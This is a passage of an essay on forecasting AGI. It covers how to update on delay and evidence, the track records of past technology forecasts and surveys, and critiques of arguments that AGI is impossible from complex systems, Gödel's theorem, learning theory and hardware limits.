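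They can get round this by following patients until long after relapses have stopped, or by assuming a particular shape for *S*, though the answer may then depend heavily on that assumption. Someone forecasting a single unbuilt technology is worse off, because they have the equivalent of one patient who hasn't relapsed. They would expect the technology to be missing today if it were impossible, and almost as strongly if it were possible but centuries away.

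Following many technologies for decades helps somewhat. The Japanese government has asked large panels of experts roughly every five years since 1971 which developments to expect over the following thirty years. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports that about 70% of the topics in the first five surveys had come true at least in part. The share that had fully come true grew with time, but the 30% that had not come true even in part did not shrink. *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (Institute for Future Engineering, 2023) covered 1,596 topics, mostly from the next two surveys, and again found that about 70% had at least partly come true.

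Relapses seem to stop at this point, but the 30% is not an estimate of how many of the topics are impossible. Yokoo says the remaining topics may be impossible within a few decades, or may have become obsolete. Experts expected a worldwide telephone-based data network called ISDN by 2004, but it lost out to other technology. Disposal of solidified nuclear waste ran into social opposition, and deep-sea mining cost too much. The 70% is also a generous count. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) shows that, about twenty years after each survey, only 28% of the topics in the first and 10% of those in the fifth had fully come true.

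The same surveys show that one can infer little from a date that keeps receding. In 1977 the experts expected a practical way to stop cancers from spreading by 1993. In 1982 they expected it by 1999 or 2003, depending on the panel, and in 1992 by 2007 or 2011. The goal stayed about 15 to 20 years away, as one would expect if it were impossible. But experts in the survey published in 1997 expected the cloning of livestock from ordinary body cells by 2015, and the birth of Dolly the sheep was announced just after those experts had answered. Of the 46 life-science topics that the 1992 survey placed after 2010, 29 had at least partly come true by the end of 2009.

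### Updating on other evidence

A forecaster can use evidence other than delay by estimating its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. The rule is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone thinks a technology has a 50% chance of being possible, which is odds of 1 to 1. They then see evidence that is five times as probable if the technology is possible as if it is impossible. The odds become 5 to 1, or 83%. The same evidence would raise a starting probability of 20% to 56%, and a starting probability of 1% to only about 5%.

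Delay changes the odds by the same rule, with *S*(*t*) as the likelihood ratio. The odds that the letter was in the desk began at 4 to 1, and seven empty drawers multiplied them by 1/8, giving 1 to 2. Because *S* can't be greater than 1, delay can never raise *p*. Only other evidence can, such as an existence proof, a calculation or an experiment.

People who start with very different probabilities can move closer together if they agree on how strongly new evidence favors one answer. Fermi gave a chain reaction a 10% chance in January 1939. Suppose Szilard gave it 60%, and both thought the fast neutrons seen that March were ten times as likely if a chain reaction was possible as if it was not. Fermi should then have moved to 53% and Szilard to 94%. They would still have disagreed, but both would have had good reason to pay for the next experiment.

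Multiplying likelihood ratios together is risky when the observations could share a cause. Suppose that Google's result on quantum error correction was ten times as likely if such correction is possible as if Kalai is right that it isn't. The later results from Harvard and from China might each deserve another factor of ten, for a total of 1,000. But that assumes that a mistake in one laboratory doesn't make mistakes in the others more likely. If a flaw common to all such experiments would give at least a 1% chance of seeing all these results even if Kalai is right, the combined ratio can't exceed 100, however many laboratories report success.

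It is best to write down both probabilities before seeing the result, because afterwards it is easy to decide that one's own side expected it all along. A forecaster should also avoid starting at exactly 0% or 100%, because no ratio can change either starting point.

### Starting values from past forecasts

A forecaster can take a starting probability from a reference class, the set of past cases that seem similar to the current one. Studies of old forecasts are an obvious source because they include successes as well as failures.

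In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published a list of 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. Richard Albright later had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale, from a remarkable success to "What were they thinking?" He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was in the top two grades. Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that about 45% of the forecasts met this standard.

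Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of estimates that each innovation was very likely to arrive by 2000. The wording is ambiguous, but Muehlhauser thinks they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 to come true. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations at even odds, give or take a factor of five, which allows probabilities as high as 83%. The innovations on the main list should have been more likely still. If Muehlhauser is right, Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident.

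Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, describes a 2022 study of three science-fiction writers. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they were famous for their stories, not for correct predictions. The research firm Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction, picked out the predictions and scored them. These are the shares that proved correct among predictions at least thirty years ahead, leaving out ambiguous ones:

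| Writer | All predictions | Predictions about what technology could do | Difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% (23 of 52) | 73% (11 of 15) | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 47% (129 of 277) | 51% (85 of 167) | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 32% (19 of 60) | 41% (14 of 34) | 6% (1 of 17) |

Karnofsky concludes that people who give the distant future moderate thought predict it about as well as one might expect, and that their main fault is claiming too much confidence. That is a reasonable reading of Asimov's and Clarke's records. But a hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were, and the scorers had to guess what would have seemed obvious decades earlier. Some of Heinlein's successes were predictions that something, such as time travel, would not happen.

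Choosing different forecasters gives much worse results. Dan Luu, a software engineer, took his from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and every one of them did badly. He scored Michio Kaku, who wrote *Physics of the Impossible*, at 3%, and a list of Ray Kurzweil's predictions that an admirer had cited as 86% correct at 7%. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by making very conservative predictions, which would raise anyone's hit rate, and betting against rash ones.

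The starting probability also depends on which field the forecaster uses as a reference class. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, found that about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with about 45% of their whole list. A forecaster who groups AGI with computing therefore starts with a much higher probability than one who groups it with human hibernation, which was among the worst-rated forecasts. Both choices are defensible, because AGI would run on computers but would also have to reproduce something that biologists only partly understand. It is sensible to try both starting values and see whether the decision changes.

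All these studies measure whether something arrived by a date, which has probability *p*(1 − *S*(*t*)), not whether it was possible. Using nuclear explosives for excavation was another of the worst-rated forecasts on the 1967 list, but the United States and the Soviet Union had already dug craters with them. A hit rate of 45% therefore shows only that at least 45% of the technologies on a list were possible. The lists also include only things that somebody expected, so they can't show how often technologies arrive after experts have called them impossible.

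Newer studies have better forecasts but a much shorter period to judge. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people, some of them experts in particular fields and others superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. This helps in deciding whom to ask about the next three years, but it doesn't show whether either group can tell a technology that will arrive in 2080 from one that never will.

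### Davidson's priors for AGI

In 2021 Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to find a starting probability for AGI without relying on a list of old forecasts. He treated each year since 1956, when AI research became a distinct field, as a failed trial. In his central case, the first year had a 1 in 300 chance of success, and after *n* failures the next year's chance was 1 in (300 + *n*). By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance for 2021 was 1 in 364. Adding up the chances for 2021 to 2036 gives about 4%. Counting research effort or computing power instead of years gave higher figures, and his central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 8%.

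Under the yearly version of this rule, *S* falls very slowly and is still 82% after 64 years. Someone who began in 1956 with a *p* of 90% would have lowered it only to 88% by the end of 2020. The rule is a reasonable way to treat a long run of failure when nobody knows how hard the problem is.

Davidson's figures are now mainly of historical interest. He deliberately left out what AI systems could already do, because he wanted to know what one should believe before looking at them. Anyone who starts from his 8% today has to update it using evidence from AI systems, including those built since 2021.

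### How a survey question can hide "never"

A survey that asks only when a technology will arrive has no option for people who think it never will. They have to name a very late year, skip the question or answer under an assumption they reject. Whichever they do, the median year can look like a forecast that the technology will certainly arrive.

Even a question about degrees of progress can leave out an answer that some respondents would give. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* criticises a question whose only choices were slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. Respondents who expected less progress than the slow scenario described could not say so.

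The same panel's later question about AGI was better because it had two parts. The institute first asked how likely it was that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that AGI exists. It then asked in which year this would happen if it did. AGI meant a system on sale that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, could outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It had to cost no more than five times as much to run as a person doing the same work.

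The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts collected in April and May of that year. Experts and superforecasters both gave a median probability of 80% that AGI will arrive this century. Assuming it does, the median arrival year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Quoting either year alone omits the 20% probability that AGI will not arrive this century.

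To put it back, multiply. If a person gives "never" 20% and has a median of 2047 for the case in which AGI does arrive, they think there is a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance of AGI by 2047. They consider it more likely than not that AGI will still be missing that year. The experts' other answers give the rest of the curve:

| Year | Chance of AGI by then, if it arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
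| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. A straight line between the experts' answers reaches that point in about 2057, seven years after the median that would appear in a headline. The table combines the medians of two separate questions, so it only roughly describes a typical panellist.

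Calling the other 20% "never" is a simplification, because that 20% also includes AGI that arrives in 2120, AGI that costs six times as much as a person, and AGI that exists while most of the panel still denies it. A panellist who was certain that AGI is physically possible could still have answered 80%. To find out how many experts think AGI is impossible, a survey would have to ask that separately, then ask the rest for a date.

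## Examining the arguments that AGI is impossible

Some scholars would put *p* for AGI close to zero. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue from the mathematics of complex systems, John Lucas and Roger Penrose from logic, Iris van Rooij and colleagues from the theory of computation, and Tim Dettmers from the limits of computer hardware. Each argument starts from something true, as Newcomb's did, so the auxiliary assumptions are the place to look for mistakes.

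### Complex systems and the wealth gamble

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) defends the claim, first made in the pair's 2022 book, that AGI is mathematically impossible. They argue that a computer runs algorithms, each of which carries out a mathematical model. Human intelligence, they argue, comes from a complex system, the body and brain, which constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, behaves differently in different contexts and has no fixed set of possible states. They conclude that because mathematics can model such a system only partially, no program can reproduce what it does, however fast the computer.

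The formal part of the argument is about ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over many separate histories. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters, in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Average wealth across many players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a single player wins about as often as they lose, and a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100, the typical player has about 50 cents after 100 rounds, while the expected wealth is about $13,000 because a few very lucky players win very large sums.

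A machine learning system adjusts itself to make few errors on past examples. In theory, it will also make few errors on new examples if they come from the same distribution as the old ones. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings keep changing in non-ergodic ways, so this condition is never met and good results in training guarantee nothing about later performance.

Landgrebe and Smith are right that the system isn't guaranteed to work, but that doesn't prove it will fail. Their own gamble shows that a process can be non-ergodic and still easy to model. Simple algebra shows that someone who stakes only a quarter of their wealth each round will typically gain about 0.6% a round. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the gamble is too simple to represent real complex systems. But since non-ergodicity alone doesn't make a process impossible to model, their argument needs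 a further reason why mathematics can't model those systems.

Theorists have also studied learners that don't assume ergodicity. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes an idealised one called AIXI, which considers every computable explanation of its observations and favours the simpler ones. No other agent can expect more reward on average over all computable environments, weighted towards simple ones. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can carry out its calculations exactly, so it is not evidence that AGI is near. But it shows that learning in a non-ergodic world involves no contradiction.

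Defenders of AGI often appeal to the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, the conjecture that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. If the brain is such a system, a computer could simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith object that the principle is unproven, and they think modern physics doesn't support it. They also argue that a simulation would need the brain's equations and starting state, which means describing roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and their surroundings. Finally, they argue that even a perfect simulation would follow only one path of one brain, so it could not predict an open environment.

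They are right that the principle is unproven. The point about particles is a good objection to copying a particular person's brain atom by atom, but it concerns what people can measure, and no law makes such a copy necessary for AGI. Their last answer sets too high a standard, because a machine that handled one lifetime as well as one person does would be an AGI, and nobody requires people to predict an open environment.

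They make a similar and fairer criticism of the universal approximation theorems, which say that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range as closely as one likes. These theorems don't show that training will find the right network, or that the function will stay the same. So the theorems don't establish that AGI is possible, but their limits don't show that it's impossible.

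### Whether a machine needs a model of the brain

Landgrebe and Smith accept that the mind is material. They also write that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and add that "that is what we call intelligence". By their own account, then, a physical object copes with an unpredictable world without a complete mathematical model of it. To rule out a machine that does the same, they have to assume that engineers could build one only by modelling the brain.

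William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university in Buffalo, attacked this assumption in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), a response to the first edition of their book. He distinguishes simulation, which produces the same results as a brain by any method, from emulation, which also reproduces how the brain gets them. He argues that AGI needs only simulation, and that the simulation can be imperfect. Landgrebe and Smith wanted self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability a mathematical proof provides, but human drivers don't have it.

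Rapaport also separates two meanings of "cannot": that mathematicians know no method for modelling complex systems, and that no such method can exist. He finds that Landgrebe and Smith assert the second but support it only with evidence for the first and the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. They compare AGI to perpetual motion, but they have no argument that covers every kind of mathematics, as Desaguliers had for every arrangement of weights. Rapaport compares their reasoning to saying that the only way to reach the Moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough.

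His alternative was less specific than a rocket. In 2023 he doubted that neural networks would be enough by themselves and suggested combining them with programs that reason by explicit rules. But he didn't need a finished design, because anyone who claims that no method can work has to rule out every method.

Landgrebe and Smith reply in effect that a trained network is also a model, and a limited one. They predict that machines will fail on sequences of words absent from their training material. To their credit, this prediction is testable, but it has done badly. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-generated proof that the standard equations of fluid flow, with an added force, can break down in finite time. Nobody had found that proof before, so it could not have been in the training material.

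### Gödel's theorem and the consistency of mathematicians

The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that one of Kurt Gödel's theorems shows that the mind is not a machine. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994.

Gödel's theorem is about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules that a computer could apply mechanically. For any such system *F* that is consistent (it never proves a contradiction) and strong enough for basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a sentence *G* about whole numbers that is true exactly when *F* can't prove it. If *F* could prove *G*, then *G* would be false, and a consistent *F* can't prove a false sentence of this kind. So *F* can't prove *G*, and *G* is true.

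Suppose somebody claims that a certain machine can do all the mathematics a person can. The statements it can prove are the theorems of some formal system *F*. Lucas argued that a mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that *G*, the Gödel sentence of *F*, is true, although the machine can't prove it. He argued that the same method works against any other machine, so no machine equals the mathematician.

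The standard reply, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave even before Lucas published, is that the mathematician has proved only that *G* is true *if* *F* is consistent, and *F* can prove that too. To assert *G* outright, the mathematician has to know that *F* is consistent. People can reasonably claim to know this about the short lists of axioms in a textbook. But a system that captured everything a human mathematician could ever prove might be enormously complicated, and nobody has shown that people could recognise it as consistent.

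Mathematicians have also been wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from a few axioms that looked sound to him, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that they led to a contradiction.

Penrose's 1994 version tries to avoid this problem. Suppose I am the system *F*, and I know that my mathematical reasoning is sound, meaning that I never prove anything false. Then I can conclude that *F* is sound, and so is the larger system *F*′ that adds the assumption "I am *F*". I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of *F*′ is true. But *F*′ can't prove this sentence, even though it was supposed to include everything I can work out from that assumption. Penrose concludes from this contradiction that I am not *F*.

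The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the contradiction comes from a different premise, that we can know our own reasoning is sound, which can lead to a contradiction without any assumption about machines. So the argument may show only that no reasoner, human or mechanical, can be certain of its own soundness. Gödel himself concluded more cautiously in 1951 that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems it can never solve. He favoured the first but knew he had not proved it.

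Alan Turing pointed out in 1947 that such theorems don't limit the intelligence of a machine that can make mistakes. People make mistakes, so an AGI could make them too and still match human intelligence.

Penrose also suggests, as Genewein and colleagues note, that understanding consciousness may require new physics that no computer can simulate, possibly connected with how quantum states collapse when measured. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that the quantum states this seems to need would last less than 10⁻¹³ seconds in the brain, whereas a neuron takes about a thousandth of a second to fire. Penrose's collaborators dispute Tegmark's figure.

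If Penrose is right, the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle is false in its usual form and an ordinary computer can't do everything a brain does. But engineers might build a machine that uses the same new physics as the brain. Penrose would also have to show that the tasks in a definition of AGI depend on that physics, which is hard to argue when ordinary computers already find new mathematical proofs.

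### A proof about learning from data

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, concede much more. They grant that thinking is a form of computation, so that a program with human-like behaviour exists. They claim to prove that nobody can find one by learning from data in any realistic amount of time.

"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" describes an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw perfect examples of situations and of what people do in them, and can use any learning method, present or future. A string of *n* bits describes each situation. For a situation *s*, a subset *B*s of the possible behaviours *B* counts as human-like, so a random choice is human-like with probability |*B*s|/|*B*|. Dr. Ingenia needs a program, no longer than some limit *K*, that does slightly better than random choice.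 She doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success doesn't shrink too fast as *n* grows.

The proof starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Given examples labelled 0 or 1, the task is to decide whether a short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable, meaning that the work grows impossibly fast as the problem gets larger. Like most such results, his proof relies on the widely believed but unproven assumption that certain hard problems have no fast solution.

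Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could give it the labelled examples, test the program it produced on fresh ones, and see whether the program beat chance. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so she has no such method. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and they call today's systems "decoys".

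Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof is flawed because its examples change halfway through. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to work on examples of human behaviour, but the proof then applies it to examples from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. Her method might learn human behaviour easily and learn nothing from the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance. The proof does show that no fast method can learn everything, but computer scientists already accepted that.

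Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Every step still holds, so the proof would also show that no program can learn to label those photographs, but a neural network learned to do so in 2012. A simpler task is to tell bright pictures from dark ones. There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible grey pictures of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades per pixel, yet a program that measures average brightness can learn the rule from a few dozen examples. It succeeds because its design suits the problem, and van Rooij and colleagues have not ruled out a design that suits human behaviour.

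They describe their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task because they gave Dr. Ingenia perfect data and a very easy target. Guerzhoy answers that they also made her task harder by requiring her to succeed with any source of examples, so the result is not a lower bound.

One could try to repair the proof by finding some part of human behaviour that is as hard to learn as the worst case. People can encrypt messages, for example. No person or machine could predict the output of a good cipher without the key, but a machine that has the key can run the cipher as a person does.

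If general intelligence required success in every possible case, people would not have it either. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) proves that if the tasks in a fixed set can be weighted in any way, an agent's lowest possible average score equals its score on its worst task. By that measure, someone who does well at 999 tasks but can't play the violin would score zero. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* similarly argues that results about computational complexity mostly describe fully general solutions as problems grow without limit. They are little help in predicting how well a particular system will do at problems of ordinary size.

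Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that AGI is learnable, and a better proof that it isn't might exist. Such a proof would need to define human-like behaviour exactly and explain why children, with the head start that evolution gives them, can learn it while no machine can. Van Rooij and colleagues are right about the more modest claim that something can be possible in principle without being inevitable or even feasible in practice.

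### Hardware, and what it costs

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, published *Why AGI Will Not Happen* in December 2025. He knows the hardware well, having developed widely used methods for running AI models on fewer chips. He argues that people who forecast AGI treat computation as abstract and forget that it happens in physical machines.

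The physics in his argument is mostly about moving data. A processor must fetch numbers from memory before working on them, and this takes longer when the memory is further away. Smaller transistors improve arithmetic much more than data movement. The forum post *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* gives an example in which 20 of Nvidia's H100 chips run a model that fills 1.6 terabytes of memory. The arithmetic for one step takes about 0.05 milliseconds, but reading the model from memory takes 27 milliseconds, so the chips' arithmetic units are busy only 0.2% of the time.

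This limits a machine's speed and cost, but not what it can compute. The limit also depends on how people use the machine. On those figures, the chips could work on about 500 requests each time they read the model before arithmetic became the bottleneck, ignoring the extra memory each request needs. A different design might avoid much of the data traffic, as brains do by storing memories in the same connections that process signals.

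Dettmers next claims that graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, stopped improving in performance per dollar around 2018. Since then, he says, manufacturers have relied on changes they can make only once, such as storing numbers in 16 bits, then 8, then 4. This clearly has a limit, since nobody can store a number in less than one bit and keep much precision. But running out of one kind of improvement doesn't prove that there are no others.

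The rest of the argument is economic. Dettmers says that steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources. Better chips used to provide most of this growth, and once they stop improving, spending has to grow instead. If each step forward takes ten times as much computing as the last, a $1 billion project is followed by one that costs $10 billion, then $100 billion. At some point nobody will pay. But this rules out AGI only if reaching it takes more steps than anyone will pay for, and Dettmers never estimates how many steps remain.

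He also leaves out part of what drives progress. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5 times a year, spending on hardware about 2.5 times, and the efficiency of algorithms about 3 times. Multiplying these gives the growth in "effective compute", and one can then see what happens if some of them stop:

| What keeps growing | Growth in effective compute per year | Time to grow tenfold |
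|---|---|---|
| Chips, spending and algorithms | 11 times | 11 months |
| Spending and algorithms | 7.5 times | 14 months |
| Algorithms only | 3 times | 25 months |

If chips stopped improving tomorrow, a tenfold increase would take three months longer. An end to rapid spending growth would matter more, and it has to come eventually, since ten more years at 2.5 times a year would multiply spending by almost 10,000. The estimate of gains from better algorithms is uncertain, and Dettmers expects those gains to shrink too. He thinks the transformer, the design behind most current language models, is already close to the physical optimum.

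Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, answered Dettmers a week later. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), a summary by the company where Fu also works, says that leading training runs often use only about 20% of the chips' arithmetic capacity, and that models in everyday use often use less than 10%. Training runs can't use all of it in practice, partly because of the data movement that Dettmers describes. Even if they could, the fivefold gain in training power would equal only about eight months of growth at recent rates.

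Dylan Patel, who founded the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, expects more from such work. He argues in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that designing models, software and chips together can turn a series of twofold gains into a hundredfold one. Even a hundredfold gain would equal about two years of recent growth, so unused capacity delays the limit Dettmers describes but doesn't remove it.

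Fu's better argument was that models lag behind chips. The models people were using in December 2025 had been trained on older hardware, so they could not show what clusters of 100,000 or more new chips would do. In September 2026, Jensen Huang wrote that OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). The gains from 4-bit numbers were also still spreading. According to SemiAnalysis, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 model in a mix of 4-bit and 8-bit numbers.

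Dettmers had given scaling, the practice of training larger models with more data and computing power, "maybe one, maybe two more years". One year has passed without a plateau. The fluid-flow proof appeared during that year, as did hundreds of other AI-written mathematical manuscripts that Genewein and colleagues mention. His longer estimate runs to December 2027, so the forecast could still come true, but it is less persuasive than it was a year ago.

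He considers AI useful. In January 2026 he wrote that AI agents should write more than 90% of code and text, and that AI had written over 95% of the text of his essay against AGI. In a debate on The MAD Podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), he and Fu agreed that agents were already valuable and that much depends on how people use them.

The disagreement is partly about what AGI means. Dettmers says that true AGI must do physical work, and that robots will have little effect because data about the physical world is expensive to collect and many household tasks aren't worth automating. He would rather fold his own laundry than let a robot do it badly, which may be a good reason not to buy the robot but doesn't show that nobody can build one. Newcomb's later case against aeroplanes was similarly that they wouldn't be useful, which is a separate argument from saying they are impossible.

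Dettmers also treats the human brain as an upper limit, much as Le Conte treated the heaviest bird. He argues that a pregnant woman has to feed two brains, that her gut could not absorb enough energy if brains were larger, and that human intelligence is therefore at a physical boundary. He adds that digital computers are close to the same limits. But even if he is right about pregnancy, a data centre doesn't get its energy from food, and one that draws a gigawatt uses as much power as 50 million brains.

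### What physics does limit

Physics sets a minimum energy for some kinds of computing. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain runs on about 20 watts, which is enough power for at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

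Neither brains nor chips come near this limit. A brain has very roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. If each passes on about one signal a second, a signal uses 7 to 70 million times the minimum energy for erasing a bit. An H100 chip performs about 3 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second on 700 watts, so each operation uses about 80 million times the minimum. The true gaps are smaller, because one signal or operation may involve erasing many bits. But Landauer's limit clearly allows a machine that does as much as a brain on the same power. The limit also applies only to erasing information, and a computer could in principle avoid most erasures by using reversible steps.

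The speed of light limits how large a fast machine can be. Light takes a millionth of a second to cross a 300-metre building, and a modern processor goes through a few thousand cycles in that time, so distant parts of a big computer have to wait for each other's signals. Signal speed limits brains much more, since the fastest nerve signals travel at about 120 metres a second.

Genewein and colleagues use such limits to ask what a superintelligence could do, which they define as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually every task. They think AI is unlikely to level off near human ability. People can copy a program with everything it has learned, run it faster on better hardware, and let thousands of copies share their experience, none of which is possible with a brain. But they stress that even a superintelligence would not be all-knowing or all-powerful.

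Some of the limits they list have nothing to do with computing power. If nobody can simulate an experiment accurately enough, someone has to run it in real time, so learning how a drug affects people after five years may take five years. Building things takes time and materials. Measurements are never perfectly precise, and in a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow quickly. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 20 days.

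Mathematics adds further limits. No program, including a superintelligence that runs on a computer, can decide for every program and input whether that program will eventually stop. Some problems probably have no fast general solution, although approximate answers are often good enough. As Genewein and colleagues admit, these limits rarely show whether a superintelligence could do a specific thing, such as cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain. Finding out would require the kind of calculation that Tsiolkovsky did for the rocket.

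### The brain as an existence proof

The strongest reason to think AGI is physically possible is that people already have general intelligence. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, runs on 20 watts, and learns languages, mathematics and trades. Unless the brain depends on something outside physics, some arrangement of matter can do these things, so no law of nature forbids general intelligence.

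No one making the four arguments disputes this. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the mind is material, van Rooij and colleagues grant that thinking is computation, and Dettmers uses the brain as an example of a physical computer. Penrose thinks the brain relies on physical processes that we don't yet understand.

Inferring from the brain that a digital computer can have general intelligence requires the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, or at least the weaker assumption that a computer can reproduce whatever matters about the brain for intelligence. Physicists know of no process in the brain that a computer could not simulate in principle. But such a simulation could still be far too slow, and nobody knows how much of the brain's detail a machine would need to copy. The success of AI systems that copy very little of it suggests that a machine may not need much.

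Each human brain also does only one person's work, and no individual could meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, which covers every mainly non-physical occupation. This gap is small, because many copies of a machine could each learn a different occupation, as people do. But there is no precedent in nature for a single system that does everything well, or for a superintelligence.

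Given these arguments, a probability of a few per cent is enough for the possibility that AGI is physically impossible. Most of that should go to Penrose's view that digital computers are the wrong kind of machine, because it is very hard to see how a physical law could allow brains but rule out AGI on every kind of machine. The probability that AGI is never built can still be higher, since people might choose not to build it.

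The existence proof doesn't show when AGI could be built either. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to human brains. Engineers can work much faster because they choose their experiments and can copy what works, but to copy the brain they would have to work out how it functions.

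## Deciding what evidence should move a forecast about AGI

A forecaster can't work out a date for AGI from the brain, so they have to estimate one from what AI systems do. Most of the weekly news about these systems should change a forecast only slightly. Comparing three hypotheses helps to judge how much. "Never" means that AGI is physically impossible, "soon" means that it will exist by 2040 (an arbitrary year), and "later" means that it is possible but won't exist by then.

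An observation should move a forecast about AGI only if its probability differs between the hypotheses that AGI will arrive soon, later, or never. The best evidence against "never" is a machine that succeeds at something an impossibility argument ruled out for any machine. Steady gains on new tasks of known difficulty hardly affect "never", because someone who thinks AGI is impossible can still expect machines to improve at many things. These gains help distinguish "soon" from "later", as do trials on real work, which are messier but closer to what AGI means. Scores on old public tests and announcements by executives are the weakest evidence, since we would expect them under all three hypotheses.

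### Proofs that nobody had written before

In an essay dated 9 October 2026, Landgrebe and Smith made the testable prediction that machines will fail on sequences of tokens absent from their training. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

Taken literally, the prediction that machines will fail at anything new was already false when it was made. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can form about 10⁹⁴ sequences of twenty tokens, while its training text contains perhaps 10¹⁴ tokens. Almost every long passage it reads or writes is therefore new to it, and models handle such passages routinely. A fairer reading is that machines will fail when a problem needs ideas that nobody has written down. Famous open problems test this well because there is no solution to copy.

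The Riemann hypothesis had been open since 1859. It is the conjecture that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line, which limits how far the number of primes below any given size can stray from its expected value. On 20 November 2026, six weeks after the date on Landgrebe and Smith's essay, the number theorist Levent Alpöge announced a proof found with Anthropic's model Claude. He published it without a paper, as source code for Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

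After a Lean check, people's main remaining job is to make sure that the theorem in the code is the one they wanted, according to Yates (2026) in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. The code for the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to about 17 million lines. Two organisations that look after Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Their statement, quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026), expresses "full confidence" in it.

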